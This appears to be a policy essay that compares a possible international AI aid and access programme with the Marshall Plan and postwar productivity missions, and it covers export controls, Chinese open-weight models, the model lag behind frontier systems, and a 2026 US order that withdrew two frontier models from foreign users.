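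According to the World Bank, a country can adopt existing AI tools, adapt them to local conditions, or advance the technology by building its own frontier models. The Bank recommends starting with adoption and expects adaptation to bring the largest benefits. Missions would be most useful for adaptation, since a clinic in Malawi cannot learn from a user manual how to adapt an AI system to its own staff, patients and unreliable power supply.

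| 1950s programme | AI counterpart | Difference that could break the analogy |
|---|---|---|
| American machines on cheap loans | Chips, cloud credits and model access | Models become outdated faster than machines, and a provider can withdraw access |
| Trips for technicians | Lessons in operating AI tools | The tools may change within months |
| Trips for managers | Visits to organisations that have reorganised around AI | Few organisations have settled methods to teach |
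| Follow-up visits for three years | Regular visits, with an AI adviser in between | Advice can be cheap and constant |

The most serious of these differences is the shortage of settled methods for using AI. American managers in 1950 had years of experience with the practices they were teaching, and their factories were plainly more productive. Organisations that use AI are still working out what to do with it. The World Bank's *Making AI work* estimated that more than 3 billion people were using generative AI each month in June 2026, but also asked why global productivity had not yet risen. A mission sent too early might bring home practices that are popular but unproven.

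The Italian firms' experience suggests how to reduce this risk. The methods that lasted were general ones, such as maintaining equipment and tracking orders, which stayed useful when the machines changed. The AI equivalents would be keeping accurate records, measuring whether a tool saves time, and deciding who checks its answers. A clinic would still need these practices after switching to another company's model.

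### What an AI mission might look like

A donor that wants to help clinics in Malawi and its neighbours could send 15 to 20 clinic managers from across these countries to hospitals that already use AI for medical screening. The 1950s organisers picked plants whose size the visitors could hope to match in ten years, so a well-run district hospital in a middle-income country would be a better host than a famous one in Boston. The managers would watch what nurses do when the model makes a mistake or the internet fails.

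Each clinic would then choose what to copy, and would get a small equipment budget and regular visits from an expert for three years. Some of the equipment could be simple. The World Bank recommends "small AI", its term for low-cost tools that can work through text messages, voice calls and basic phones.

Organisers would have to recruit participants as well as accept applications. In Italy the smaller and less productive firms were the least likely to apply, and the same could happen with rural clinics. Reserving places for them would help, as would sending an expert to clinics whose managers cannot leave for a month.

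Public services may be a better place to start than private companies. Clinics in the same health system have little reason to hide good methods from one another, so a ministry could ask each manager to train others after the trip. In a competitive industry, the donor might have to train many more firms to get the same effect. It could also train suppliers together with their customers, since their interests conflict less, as with the Chinese steelworks and its suppliers.

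Sending people abroad would not fix every weakness. The Center for Global Development emphasises better governance and conditions that let businesses use AI productively. A clinic manager who returns with new ideas will not be able to use many of them if the clinic has no electricity.

### Could an AI adviser replace the trip?

In 1952, a manager had to cross the Atlantic to question an American expert. Managers today can ask a chatbot how to organise a stockroom and get a good answer in seconds. If AI can also teach people how to use AI, missions may be an expensive way to deliver advice they can already get.

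Giorcelli suggests three reasons why other Italian firms did not copy the trained ones. They may not have known about the new methods, may not have believed they were profitable, or may not have known how to introduce them. An AI adviser can help a great deal with the first and third problems. It is less likely to overcome disbelief, because a manager who thinks her clinic runs well has no reason to ask it for advice, though spending a month in a better clinic might change her mind.

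A chatbot's advice also depends on what the manager tells it, whereas the American experts who visited Italian firms could see problems the owner had not thought to mention, such as a neglected machine.

There is some evidence from China that AI can replace experience. Innovative Human Capital summarises a study of new firms which found that, after ChatGPT appeared, the share of founders who had recently started another company fell sharply in areas with high AI use. This suggests AI was helping beginners who lacked practical know-how. The effects were largest in fields like retail and business services, and small or negative in construction and manufacturing. The study was not a randomised trial, and areas with high AI use may differ in other ways.

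AI will probably replace parts of a mission before it replaces the whole. It can already do much of the classroom teaching and translation, and answer questions between an expert's visits. As AI agents get better at working with a firm's accounts and orders, they may also spot problems the owner has missed, if the firm keeps those records on a computer. The visit to a working example and the expert who walks around the building will be harder to replace.

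### What if the machines contain the know-how?

A more radical argument is that poor countries will need AI-powered machines far more than they need training. *How to accelerate catch-up growth after transformative AI* (Proenca, 2026) considers a world in which machines can do most economically valuable work. Growth would then depend on owning these machines, so governments should do everything they can to help local firms acquire them. According to the summary of this reasoning in *Six takes on AI and global development* (Tadepalli, 2026), productive knowledge becomes part of the machine, as in a self-driving tractor or a crop-spraying drone, and the main obstacle is the cost of importing it.

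If this is right, the Italian and Chinese studies will become less useful as a guide. Tangshan's workers wasted steel because they did not understand their furnace. They would have needed Soviet teachers less if the furnace could have run itself, detected flaws and ordered its own spare parts.

Even so, people would need some know-how of their own. A drone can fly itself, but its owner still has to judge whether spraying is worth the cost and find buyers for a larger harvest. Proenca advises finding out where each country's firms get stuck and then removing the obstacle, which is close to what the American experts did on their follow-up visits.

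Proenca also gives a reason not to rely on advice alone. He argues that the Democratic Republic of the Congo would gain little from AI that does only office work, because it lacks roads, trucks, houses and food. He describes a possible future in which machines can do most physical work, but does not predict when it will arrive. Until then, training is likely to be the better investment wherever firms already have equipment that they use badly. If that future comes, donors should move more of their money into helping firms buy machines.

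### Know-how that nobody can take back

Training avoids the commitment problem that comes with model access. A country keeps what it has learned, so it does not have to trust the giver's promises about the future. When the Soviet experts left China in 1960, they took their technical documents with them, but the engineers they had taught went on improving their plants for decades.

For the same reason, training gives the giver no lasting leverage, and it can strengthen a future rival. The Soviet Union trained engineers from China, an ally that became an opponent within about a decade. The training helped China most in learning to develop technology on its own, which is what a cautious giver would worry about.

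A leader in AI can limit this danger by teaching people to use AI rather than build it. Showing a Malawian clinic how to check a diagnosis doesn't help anyone win an AI race. Teaching engineers to train large models efficiently could help a lot, and would be closer to power sharing. Some skills, such as running a big data centre, fall in between.

Missions would do little to restrain China, which has plenty of its own AI engineers and companies to learn from. They could matter more to a capable middle power such as South Korea. If its hospitals and manufacturers learned to get more out of foreign models, access to those models would be more valuable, and building a national rival might seem less urgent. This would work only if South Koreans expected the access to last.

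## Where did the Marshall Plan fail, and whom did it leave out?

The Marshall Plan brought Western European countries closer together but deepened their split with the Soviet Union, which refused to join and kept its neighbours out. Some recipients gained little, and the United States rarely punished those that broke its rules. An AI programme limited to American allies could also deepen the split with countries it leaves out, and it might do less to bring its members together, because they are hardly racing one another now.

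### How the Soviet Union came to refuse

Soviet leaders took Marshall's offer seriously at first. *New Evidence on the Soviet Rejection of the Marshall Plan, 1947* (Parrish and Narinsky, 1994) uses Soviet archives to describe the advice those leaders received. The economist Evgenii Varga told the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that the United States was heading for a slump in which production would fall by 20% and ten million people would lose their jobs. He argued that to avoid it, the Americans would have to sell goods abroad on credit, even to countries that could never repay them. If Varga was right, Moscow could hope for American credits without harsh conditions.

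Nikolai Novikov, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, was more suspicious. He thought the Americans wanted to build a Western European bloc against the Soviet Union. But he also advised Moscow to attend the talks, where it might shape the programme or obstruct the bloc.

On 22 June 1947 Molotov encouraged Poland, Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia to ask to take part. A few days later he arrived in Paris to meet the British and French foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault. He brought more than 100 staff, far more than he needed just to refuse.

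The talks failed over the form of the request to Washington. Britain and France wanted a committee to examine every country's needs and resources and combine them in one programme. Molotov wanted to add together separate lists written by each government. He feared that a joint programme would redirect Eastern Europe's trade, which Moscow had been turning towards itself since 1945, and leave the region supplying raw materials to Western factories. He also refused to let the plan use German industry until the Western powers settled Soviet claims for war reparations.

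Moscow's spies made agreement even less likely. On 30 June Molotov learned from sources in London that British and American officials had already privately agreed on much of the plan. The officials saw Germany as the key to Europe's recovery and would oppose paying the Soviet Union reparations from current German production. Molotov left a few days later, warning that the plan would split Europe into two groups of states.

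### How Moscow kept its neighbours out

Britain and France then invited 22 other European countries to a second conference. On 5 July Moscow asked the Communist leaders of Eastern Europe to attend, prevent a unanimous decision and walk out with as many other delegations as they could. The next night it asked them to delay their replies, and on the night of 7 July it advised them to stay away.

By then Czechoslovakia had publicly accepted. Its Communist prime minister, Klement Gottwald, told a Soviet diplomat that his coalition government would not support reversing the decision. Stalin summoned him and several ministers to Moscow. According to the Czechoslovak minutes, which Kaplan and Mastný presented to English-speaking readers, the meeting took place on 9 July. Stalin told the delegation that attending would break the front of the Slav states and help the West isolate the Soviet Union.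 Czechoslovakia withdrew within two days. Its non-Communist foreign minister, Jan Masaryk, reportedly told friends, "I returned as a lackey of the Soviet Government."

Eight of the 22 countries stayed away: Albania, Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Finland, Hungary, Poland, Romania and Yugoslavia. Several had wanted to come, and Polish and Czechoslovak officials had told the Americans so. Their enthusiasm seems to have alarmed Stalin because it showed how strongly American money could attract governments that Communists did not yet fully control.

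In September 1947 the Soviet Union gathered nine Communist parties in Poland to found the Cominform to coordinate them. Stalin's deputy Andrei Zhdanov told the meeting that the world had divided into two camps, an idea missing from the early drafts of his speech. He criticised the French and Italian parties for relying on elections and coalitions. Within weeks, waves of strikes hit both countries, but the strikes pushed their governments further to the right and closer to the United States.

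The new Soviet policy achieved its aims in Eastern Europe. Communists took full control of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and had eliminated legal opposition in Hungary by the end of that year. In 1949 the Soviet Union and its allies founded Comecon, an economic organisation of their own.

### Did the West want a refusal?

Bevin and Bidault both told the American ambassador in Paris that they hoped the Soviets would refuse to cooperate. They had invited Molotov largely for domestic reasons. The French government had just expelled its Communist ministers, and openly excluding Moscow could have caused a political crisis.

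American officials also set terms that Moscow was unlikely to accept. They had decided that Eastern European countries could take part only if they gave up their almost exclusive trade with the Soviet Union. Molotov wanted something like Lend-Lease, the wartime programme that had supplied America's allies. Will Clayton, the State Department official who negotiated with the British, would not even allow the term in a joint memorandum.

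Cox and Kennedy-Pipe (2005) argue in *The Tragedy of American Diplomacy?* that American policy was at least as responsible as Soviet policy for dividing Europe. They contend that Stalin did not want Europe divided, because he knew the Soviet Union would lose a long economic contest, and that more flexible Western terms in Paris might have prevented the division.

The historian Günter Bischof rejects this argument in *The Advent of Neo-Revisionism?* (2005), pointing out that Germany was already splitting. The Americans had stopped sending reparations to the Soviet zone in May 1946, and the British and American zones had merged in January 1947. In the weeks around Marshall's speech, Hungary's Communists were driving the country's prime minister into exile, which suggests that Stalin would not have tolerated more Western influence there. Bischof adds that Cox and Kennedy-Pipe have no new Soviet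 documents showing that Stalin was ready to compromise. But he also sees growing agreement among historians that Stalin wanted cooperation over Germany until early 1947, and that British and American actions caused its partition.

There is strong evidence that Western governments hoped for a Soviet refusal. It is much less certain whether Stalin would have accepted better terms, since the most important Kremlin papers were still closed when these historians wrote. Narinsky calls the Soviet walkout a serious blunder because it gave the plan's organisers what they wanted. Bidault could not understand the walkout and thought Molotov had chosen the only course that was certain to lose.

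The Soviet Union might have stayed if the Western governments had accepted more flexible terms and simply added up each country's list of needs, as Molotov proposed. But the plan would then have lost the joint examination of needs, which made governments disclose their economic figures to one another.

### Aid tied to an embargo

The United States also used the plan to restrict trade with countries outside it. The *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948* required the ECA to withhold, as far as practicable, materials for goods that a recipient would make for a non-participating European country, if American officials would have denied those goods an export licence on security grounds. For example, a British factory could not expect American steel for a machine bound for Poland if those officials would have blocked the export of the same machine from the United States to Poland.

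Britain complied but presented its controls as its own policy. In March 1949 Harold Wilson, the trade minister, told Parliament that his government had discussed the rule with the Americans many times. According to Hansard (1949), he announced controls on additional goods "in the interests of national security" and did not publish the American list.

Congress tightened the trade conditions on aid after the Korean War began. According to a statement by President Truman held by the Truman Library, a June 1951 measure required countries receiving economic aid to certify every month that they had shipped no banned goods to the Soviet bloc, though American officials could grant exceptions. In October Congress replaced this measure and the 1948 rule with the Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act, known as the Battle Act. The House approved it unanimously and the Senate by 55 votes to 16, according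 to the Office of the Historian.

| Goods a recipient let through to the Soviet bloc | What happened to its American aid under the Battle Act |
|---|---|
| Arms, ammunition and atomic materials | All aid ended, with no exceptions |
| Petroleum, strategic transport equipment and key goods for making arms | All aid ended, unless the president found that this would clearly harm American security |
| Other goods that the United States wanted to control | All aid ended if the president found that the country was not cooperating effectively |

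By the end of 1952 American officials knew of no recipient that had shipped arms or atomic materials. They did know of about $5.8 million of shipments in the middle category, but Truman continued aid to the countries responsible every time. The Netherlands had let oil-drilling equipment go to Poland, Italy a grinding machine to Romania, and Denmark a 13,000-ton tanker to the Soviet Union. Britain, France and Italy had then allowed shipments of machinery, ball bearings and other goods worth $2.5 million.

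He explained the last of these decisions in a letter to Congress, which is also held at the Truman Library. The European governments had approved the sales before the embargo list took effect in January 1952. In many cases the Soviet bloc had already delivered timber, grain or coal in exchange, and the Europeans did not want to break their contracts. At Washington's request they reviewed the remaining orders and cancelled about a quarter of them by value.

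Truman also thought that cutting off aid would defeat its purpose. It would endanger $25 billion of American investment in Western Europe over $2.5 million of goods. Italy bought an eighth of its imported coal from the Soviet bloc, and Britain relied on Eastern grain and timber. Without American aid, they would have needed to trade more with the East. Time reported that President Eisenhower later also chose not to cut off aid when five allies shipped about $6 million of strategic goods.

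The threat to end aid therefore gave the Americans a way to start negotiations but was too drastic to carry out. It is hard to say how much the threat restrained the Europeans. Britain had controlled strategic exports before the United States did, and it had its own reasons not to arm the Soviet Union. The official figures also leave out undetected smuggling.

An AI programme for American allies would probably have a similar condition, making access to models and compute depend on a country's controls on chip exports to China. These controls are in one respect easier to enforce than those of the 1950s, because only a few companies make advanced chips and the machines that produce them, whereas hundreds of European firms could make a pump or a ball bearing. But an ally that loses Chinese customers will expect compensation, and a threat to withdraw all its AI access would be no more believable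 than the Battle Act's threat was. Cancelling a quarter of existing orders may be a realistic guide to what an ally with contracts to honour will give up.

### Weak results inside the plan

Greece shows how little recovery aid can achieve during a war. Its civil war lasted until 1949 and drove hundreds of thousands of Greeks from their homes. The 1948 act provided up to $275 million for Greece and Turkey under a separate programme of mainly military aid. A government at war cannot easily balance its budget, and farmers who have fled their villages have little use for new roads. Greece halted its inflation only after halving the value of its currency in 1953, when the plan had already ended. Its economy then grew quickly for two decades, so some of the aid may have brought benefits later.

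Britain received the most aid, but it grew more slowly than the other large recipients and resisted American advice more than they did. It had reason to be wary, having promised, as a condition of an American loan in 1946, to let foreigners exchange pounds for dollars. When it did so in 1947, they rushed to sell pounds, and Ritschl notes that Britain stopped the exchange after six weeks. American pressure worked better in occupied Germany, where Washington blocked a British plan to nationalise the Ruhr's coal mines.

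Britain had some success. It had less lost ground to recover than West Germany, and De Long and Eichengreen report that its annual productivity growth rose from 1% between the wars to 2.4% in the 1950s and 1960s. But Britain's large share of the aid shows that need was not the only criterion for allocating it. Ritschl describes research arguing that nearly half the aid never reached the former battlefields and instead bought political support in Britain and France.

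Some of the aid also served American sellers. Under the 1948 act:

- At least half the tonnage of goods bought in the United States had to travel on American ships, as far as these were available at market rates.
- The ECA normally had to buy a farm product in the United States if American farmers had a surplus of it.
- American mills had to grind at least a quarter of the donated American wheat into flour, which kept the by-products at home as animal feed.

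Such rules can reduce what aid is worth. If American ships charged 60% more than foreign ones, sending half the cargo on them would raise the total freight bill by 30%. The rules probably helped to win votes, though, and Europe might have received less aid without them. But the law also directed the ECA to buy oil outside the United States where possible, to protect American supplies. An AI donor could face a similar trade-off between support for the aid and its value if its own cloud companies wanted a share of the business. If they charged 30% more than the cheapest supplier, $10 million of credits would buy about $7.7 million of computing at the cheapest supplier's prices.

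### Aid to colonial powers

The plan also supported countries that were fighting to keep their colonies. Marshall aid covered the Netherlands' overseas territories, including Indonesia, where nationalists had declared independence in 1945. On 19 December 1948 Dutch forces launched a major offensive and captured the nationalist leaders. Within days the ECA suspended aid meant for Indonesia but continued aid to the Netherlands itself.

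This did little to limit the war directly, because aid to the Netherlands could still free Dutch money for the army. The 1948 act let the ECA end all aid to a country if changed conditions made the aid inconsistent with the American national interest. Some senators wanted to stop all aid to the Netherlands.

The threat to withhold military aid may have mattered more than the suspension. In the spring of 1949 Secretary of State Dean Acheson warned the Dutch that Congress was unlikely to give them military aid while the conflict continued. The Netherlands recognised Indonesia's independence that December. It was also under pressure from the United Nations and facing a guerrilla war it could not win, so nobody can say how much American aid influenced the decision.

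The United States did not apply the same principle to France. In his 1952 letter defending continued aid, Truman counted the French war in Indochina as a contribution to the free world's security. Washington treated the two colonial wars differently mainly because the nationalists in Indonesia had crushed a Communist revolt, while Communists led those in Indochina.

AI aid could create similar problems. An ally that receives free compute for its hospitals can use its own chips for surveillance or weapons, whatever rules apply to the donated compute. The donor would have to look at everything the ally's government does with AI and decide in advance what would make it stop the aid.

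### Copies of the plan

The United States first tried the Marshall formula outside Europe in the same law that created the plan. One chapter of that law, the China Aid Act, authorised up to $463 million for the Nationalist government and placed most of the money under the European programme's rules where they fitted. It also provided for a joint commission of two Americans and three Chinese to improve life in the countryside. The Nationalists lost the mainland to the Communists in 1949, and the commission moved with them to Taiwan, where it supported a successful land reform. The government there controlled its territory and could carry out the commission's advice.

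In 1991, De Long and Eichengreen warned against expecting too much from a Marshall Plan for Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union. Besides missing laws and courts, they worried about the effects of decades in which these countries had treated entrepreneurs as public enemies. They thought aid to a central government might even delay reform by helping it keep running industries that it should sell. The workers who had led the revolt against Communism might also turn against reform, because many had well-paid jobs in subsidised heavy industry and would be among the first to lose them. De Long and Eichengreen still thought aid could make reform easier for people to bear, though they called it a gamble, as the original plan had been.

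A similar gamble later failed badly in Afghanistan. In 2014 the American inspector general for Afghan reconstruction reported that the United States had committed more money there than to the whole Marshall Plan, after adjusting for inflation. The total had reached about $145 billion when the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. More than half had gone to the Afghan security forces, so the comparison with the Marshall Plan is imperfect. But the civilian programmes also suffered from corruption, and from pressure on officials to spend money faster than Afghan institutions could use it.

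A ministry that cannot pay its nurses on time will probably struggle to run an AI system for its clinics, however much compute it receives. But none of these cases shows that aid to poor or unstable countries is useless.

### A bloc or an inclusive programme?

American officials meant the Marshall Plan mainly as a defence against economic collapse in Western Europe. Parrish concludes that Soviet leaders could not distinguish it from an attack on their position in Eastern Europe, partly because some of the plan's designers hoped to draw countries away from Moscow. Each side took steps to protect itself that the other saw as aggression.

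Beijing could see an AI programme for American allies in much the same way. The programme would give China's neighbours better technology while asking them to help keep chips out of China. Chinese leaders might respond by speeding up their own AI programme and attaching conditions to the AI models they share. In models of AI races, greater hostility between competitors tends to make them less careful.

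A bloc was worth this risk in 1947 partly because it could calm dangerous rivalries among its members. France and Germany had fought three wars in 70 years. The countries an AI bloc would bring together are mostly allies already, and few of them could compete at the frontier. Suppose rivalry among them adds 2 percentage points to the risk of an AI disaster, and rivalry between the United States and China adds 10. A bloc that ended all rivalry among the allies would cut the total from 12 points to 10. But if it also raised the risk from the rivalry with China by more than a fifth, the total would be higher than without the bloc.

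The figures are invented, but the proportions are plausible. The case for a bloc has to rest mostly on other advantages, such as spreading economic gains or enforcing export controls.

| | Bloc of allies | Programme that includes China |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Fewer members to persuade | Long negotiations, and either power could stall them |
| What members can share | Compute, advanced models and security help | Mainly safety knowledge and civilian uses |
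| Effect on the main race | May sharpen it | Could slow it, if both sides keep their promises |
| Risk from members | An ally leaks technology | A rival learns from the programme or obstructs it |
| Choice for importing countries | May have to pick a side | Can deal with both |

Including a rival in a programme also creates a serious risk of sabotage from within. If Moscow's allies had followed its instructions of 5 July 1947, they would have attended the conference in order to wreck it. The OEEC needed unanimous agreement and could hardly have worked with such members. A body that includes both the United States and China should therefore not give either of them a veto over everyone else's projects.

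The analogy may exaggerate how much an AI bloc would change. Bischof's chronology suggests that the Marshall Plan sped up a division that had already begun, and the United States and China were rivals long before anyone proposed an AI bloc. China also has more to offer than the Soviet Union did. Moscow had no substitute for American dollars and controlled its neighbours by force, whereas China gives away strong AI models and trades heavily with most American allies. It could respond to a bloc with better offers as well as threats. Importing countries might gain from the competition, although the United States and China would still be racing each other.

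Excluding China is easiest to justify for advanced chips and model weights, which would directly strengthen a rival. It is much harder to justify for safety research, accident reports and testing methods, since an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too. In 1947 the Western powers offered Moscow a single package, so it could not reject joint economic planning without rejecting the whole offer. An AI programme could keep its parts separate. China could then join the work on safety without opening its whole industry to inspection, and importing countries could accept American help without giving up Chinese models for ordinary civilian uses.

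China would also have to believe that the invitation was sincere. Bevin and Bidault invited the Soviet Union but hoped it would decline, and within two weeks Soviet spies had told Molotov what the two ministers were planning. If the United States makes China an offer, it should assume that China will learn whether the United States wants it to accept.

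## What is on offer now, and how easily can it be withdrawn?

In late 2026 the largest offers to excluded countries are sales. The United States licenses chip sales to countries that can pay, and helps American companies sell complete AI systems abroad. Chinese companies give away strong models, but users must supply their own computers. The plans aimed at poorer countries consist mostly of targets and voluntary charters. Washington can stop most American offers almost at once, as it showed in June, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

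### American chips and export packages

The main American scheme is the American SI Exports Program. It was called the American AI Exports Program until the administration began saying "super intelligence" instead of AI. Through the program, groups of companies offer foreign buyers a package of hardware, data services, models, security and applications. The International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) counted 78 applications in July. In November the Commerce Department chose the first 33, as Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*.

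American diplomats will present the packages to foreign governments as a menu. A package that a buyer chooses gets a faster export review, help from American officials and a priority referral for federal financing. The buyer still has to pay for the package, and a referral does not guarantee a loan. The US Export-Import Bank's past lending for AI exports was very small.

Buyers also have to accept an American system with no Chinese parts. The April call for proposals excluded Chinese companies and technologies, according to Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). A second phase, which opened for applications on 30 November, covers single deals that leave out some layers. That should suit a government that needs chips but already has software it likes.

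The number of packages is a poor measure of how much new access the programme creates. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the programme to approve deals that companies would have made anyway. For example, a Dutch bank that was already going to rent American servers gains nothing except perhaps a quicker licence. Nor does the programme help a Malawian hospital that cannot afford the servers, unless someone finances them.

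In the biggest recent deal, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed on 23 November to authorise the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar through 2028 (*Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. These figures are ceilings on future exports, so Qatar may end up with far fewer chips.

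Qatar has about three million people and could receive one chip for every ten residents. It accepts rules on who can enter the buildings, who can use the chips remotely and how operators check their customers. The Commerce Department also linked the deal to a 2025 economic partnership worth at least $1.2 trillion, which includes Qatari investment in the United States. Marshall aid went to countries that could not earn enough dollars, whereas Qatar has dollars to invest.

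Other countries are finding chips harder to buy. A week before the Qatar deal, the Commerce Department restricted chip sales to third-party data centres in countries under American arms embargoes. The same rule required licences for five more countries, Johnson (2026) reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*. The State Department launched a programme for allies in August to speed up trade in AI-related materials, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

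### Offers from China, the United Nations and companies

China's most valuable offer is the strong AI models whose weights its companies publish. People have already downloaded these models and can run them without a treaty or subscription. According to Lawfare, an online journal of national-security law, Chinese open-weight models handled less than 2% of the traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes software developers' requests to many different models. In 2026 they had about 61% of the usage among OpenRouter's top models. The later figure counts only the most popular models, and neither figure shows what ministries or hospitals use, but they do show that many developers with a free choice are choosing Chinese models.

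The Chinese government's own offer is mostly diplomatic. In 2024 the government promised developing countries a series of training courses, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. It asks for political support more than money. A country that backs the new body helps China shape global AI rules, and may also hope for better treatment from Chinese suppliers.

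The United Nations has provided meetings and advice so far. In 2025 the General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. António Guterres has set a target of raising $3 billion for AI in developing countries. The UN would ask recipients for less than a frontier state would, but it has no frontier models or large stock of chips, so it can share only what donors give it.

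The New Delhi Declaration of February 2026 places few obligations on its many endorsers. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) listed 88 of them, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* later listed 91. The declaration's Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI aims to make basic AI resources more affordable, but it is voluntary, and the endorsing countries have only "taken note" of it, according to News On AIR (2026). The declaration also describes a shared collection of tests and safety tools, and a platform for copying successful AI projects from one country to another. Both could help a clinic in Malawi if someone pays to build and maintain them.

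Companies also make offers. In 2025 OpenAI offered to help governments build data centres and to supply versions of ChatGPT adapted to their countries. In return, it expected partner countries to invest in Stargate, its data-centre project. Salesforce, which leads one of the 33 export packages, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. Anthropic has given selected organisations abroad access to a model that finds security flaws, after they met its security requirements.

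| Offer | What has arrived | What is still a promise or a permission | What the recipient gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export packages | A menu of 33 packages | Faster licences and possible federal loans | Payment, and a system without Chinese technology |
| American deal with Qatar | An agreement to license exports | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Payment and security checks, alongside a wider investment deal |
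| Chinese open-weight models | Complete models, free to download | Future versions | Its own compute |
| Chinese governance initiative | Some training | A world organisation based in Shanghai | Diplomatic support |
| UN capacity building | A scientific panel and a yearly dialogue | $3 billion | Little |
| New Delhi Declaration | A text with about 90 endorsers | Cheaper access and shared tools | Nothing binding |
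| Company offers | Subscriptions and some security help | New data centres | Payment, investment or better security |

### How far behind are the free models?

On 3 December, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed one. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the gap by finding the first day on which a publicly available closed model scored as high as the open-weight model on an index of many tests. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

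The gap depends partly on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. No better open-weight model appeared in the next 29 days, so the gap grew by 29 days. A strong new open-weight release would shrink it again.

The gap has stayed in much the same range since 2024. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out that year, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. A government could therefore plan on getting most new abilities for free two to six months after the first customers pay for them. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap to what the laboratories can use is probably larger.

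How much a delay matters depends on the work. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that open and closed models can both do tasks that would take a person less than eight hours. For tasks of eight to twelve hours, open models that can do them arrive about four months after closed ones. Few jobs in a tax office or a clinic involve tasks that long. Delay matters more in defending a power grid, because an attacker with a newer model could find flaws that the defender's model misses. Open models are six to seven months behind in hacking ability, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

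A free model can also be expensive to run. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they need 1,100 gigabytes of memory, so it would take fourteen of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold them. South Korea has plenty of these chips. Malawi would probably have to rent them abroad, from a company that could also cut off its access, or use a much smaller model. Some small models are already useful. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on a phone without a signal.

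The more capable the open-weight models a recipient country can run, the less it loses if it is cut off from closed ones. If South Korea refuses an American condition and loses access to the best closed models, it can switch to open-weight models that are a few months behind on most tasks. The United States can therefore demand only as much as those few months are worth to South Korea.

The outside option also has a weakness, because a country keeps the version it has downloaded but nobody has promised it the next one. If open-weight releases stopped today and closed models kept improving, the gap between them would grow from 93 days to 458 in a year. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data, so users could not easily rebuild and improve the model themselves.

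### Relief that could stop and aid that was meant to last

The United States learned in the 1940s how much the expected length of a programme matters. Before the Marshall Plan, much of the aid to Europe came through the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration (UNRRA), which 44 countries had founded in 1943. UNRRA spent nearly $4 billion on food, clothing, medicine, livestock and machinery. The United States paid almost three-quarters of this, but UNRRA, an international body, decided how to spend it, and much of it went to countries under Soviet influence. In 1946 the United States decided not to renew its contribution. UNRRA's work in Europe ended the next year, as the dollar shortage was getting worse.

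A government could use UNRRA's supplies to feed people, but it could not sensibly plan a steelworks around them. The Marshall Plan was a better basis for planning because the 1948 law set out a programme lasting until the middle of 1952.

Even so, the plan was not a guarantee, because Congress voted on it every year. In June 1948 the House of Representatives tried to make the first year's funds last for fifteen months, which would have cut monthly spending by a fifth. The Senate resisted, and the final law let the president spend the money in twelve months if he thought it necessary. The plan also ended six months early, when Congress merged it into a programme centred on military aid. Europeans had reason to trust the plan mainly because the United States badly wanted them to recover and would have damaged its own policy by stopping.

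Recipients have less reason to invest in using a foreign model if they might lose access to it. Suppose a health ministry must spend 10 units of money on new records and training before it can use a model that would then save it 4 a year for five years. With guaranteed access, it would save 20 in total. If there is a 10% chance each year that access ends for good before that year's savings arrive, the expected savings fall to 14.7, which still justifies the spending. If the chance is 30%, they fall to 7.8, which is less than the ministry would spend.

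Now suppose that after losing access, the ministry could switch to a downloaded model that saves 3 a year. Even with a 30% yearly risk of losing access, its expected savings are 16.9, and it should go ahead. Free Chinese models therefore make it safer for a country to accept an American offer, even as they weaken American threats to cut off access.

### What foreign users lost in June 2026

An order issued on Friday 12 June made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It covered "any foreign national, whether inside or outside the United States", including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to CFR's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance*. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) explains that Anthropic shut everyone out because it could not check the nationality of so many users. Access returned 18 days later, according to Lawfare, and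 users had both models back by 1 July.

The direct loss was small. Fable 5 had been out for only three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it. A Dutch software company that switched to it on the Tuesday had to switch back on the Friday. The order covered only those two models, and customers could return to older ones. Americans also lost both models for the same 18 days.

Foreign users no longer knew what they could count on, which was the more lasting loss. The US government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, and people disagree about what prompted it. CFR mentions a claim that Anthropic had shared a powerful version with a South Korean telecommunications company without White House permission. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* points instead to Amazon's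 report of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards.

An allied government that doesn't know which explanation is right has to prepare for both. It should get American approval before asking a company for its strongest model, in case the South Korean deal was the cause. It should also keep a second supplier, in case the cause was the jailbreak, since any customer could then lose a model whenever someone finds a serious flaw.

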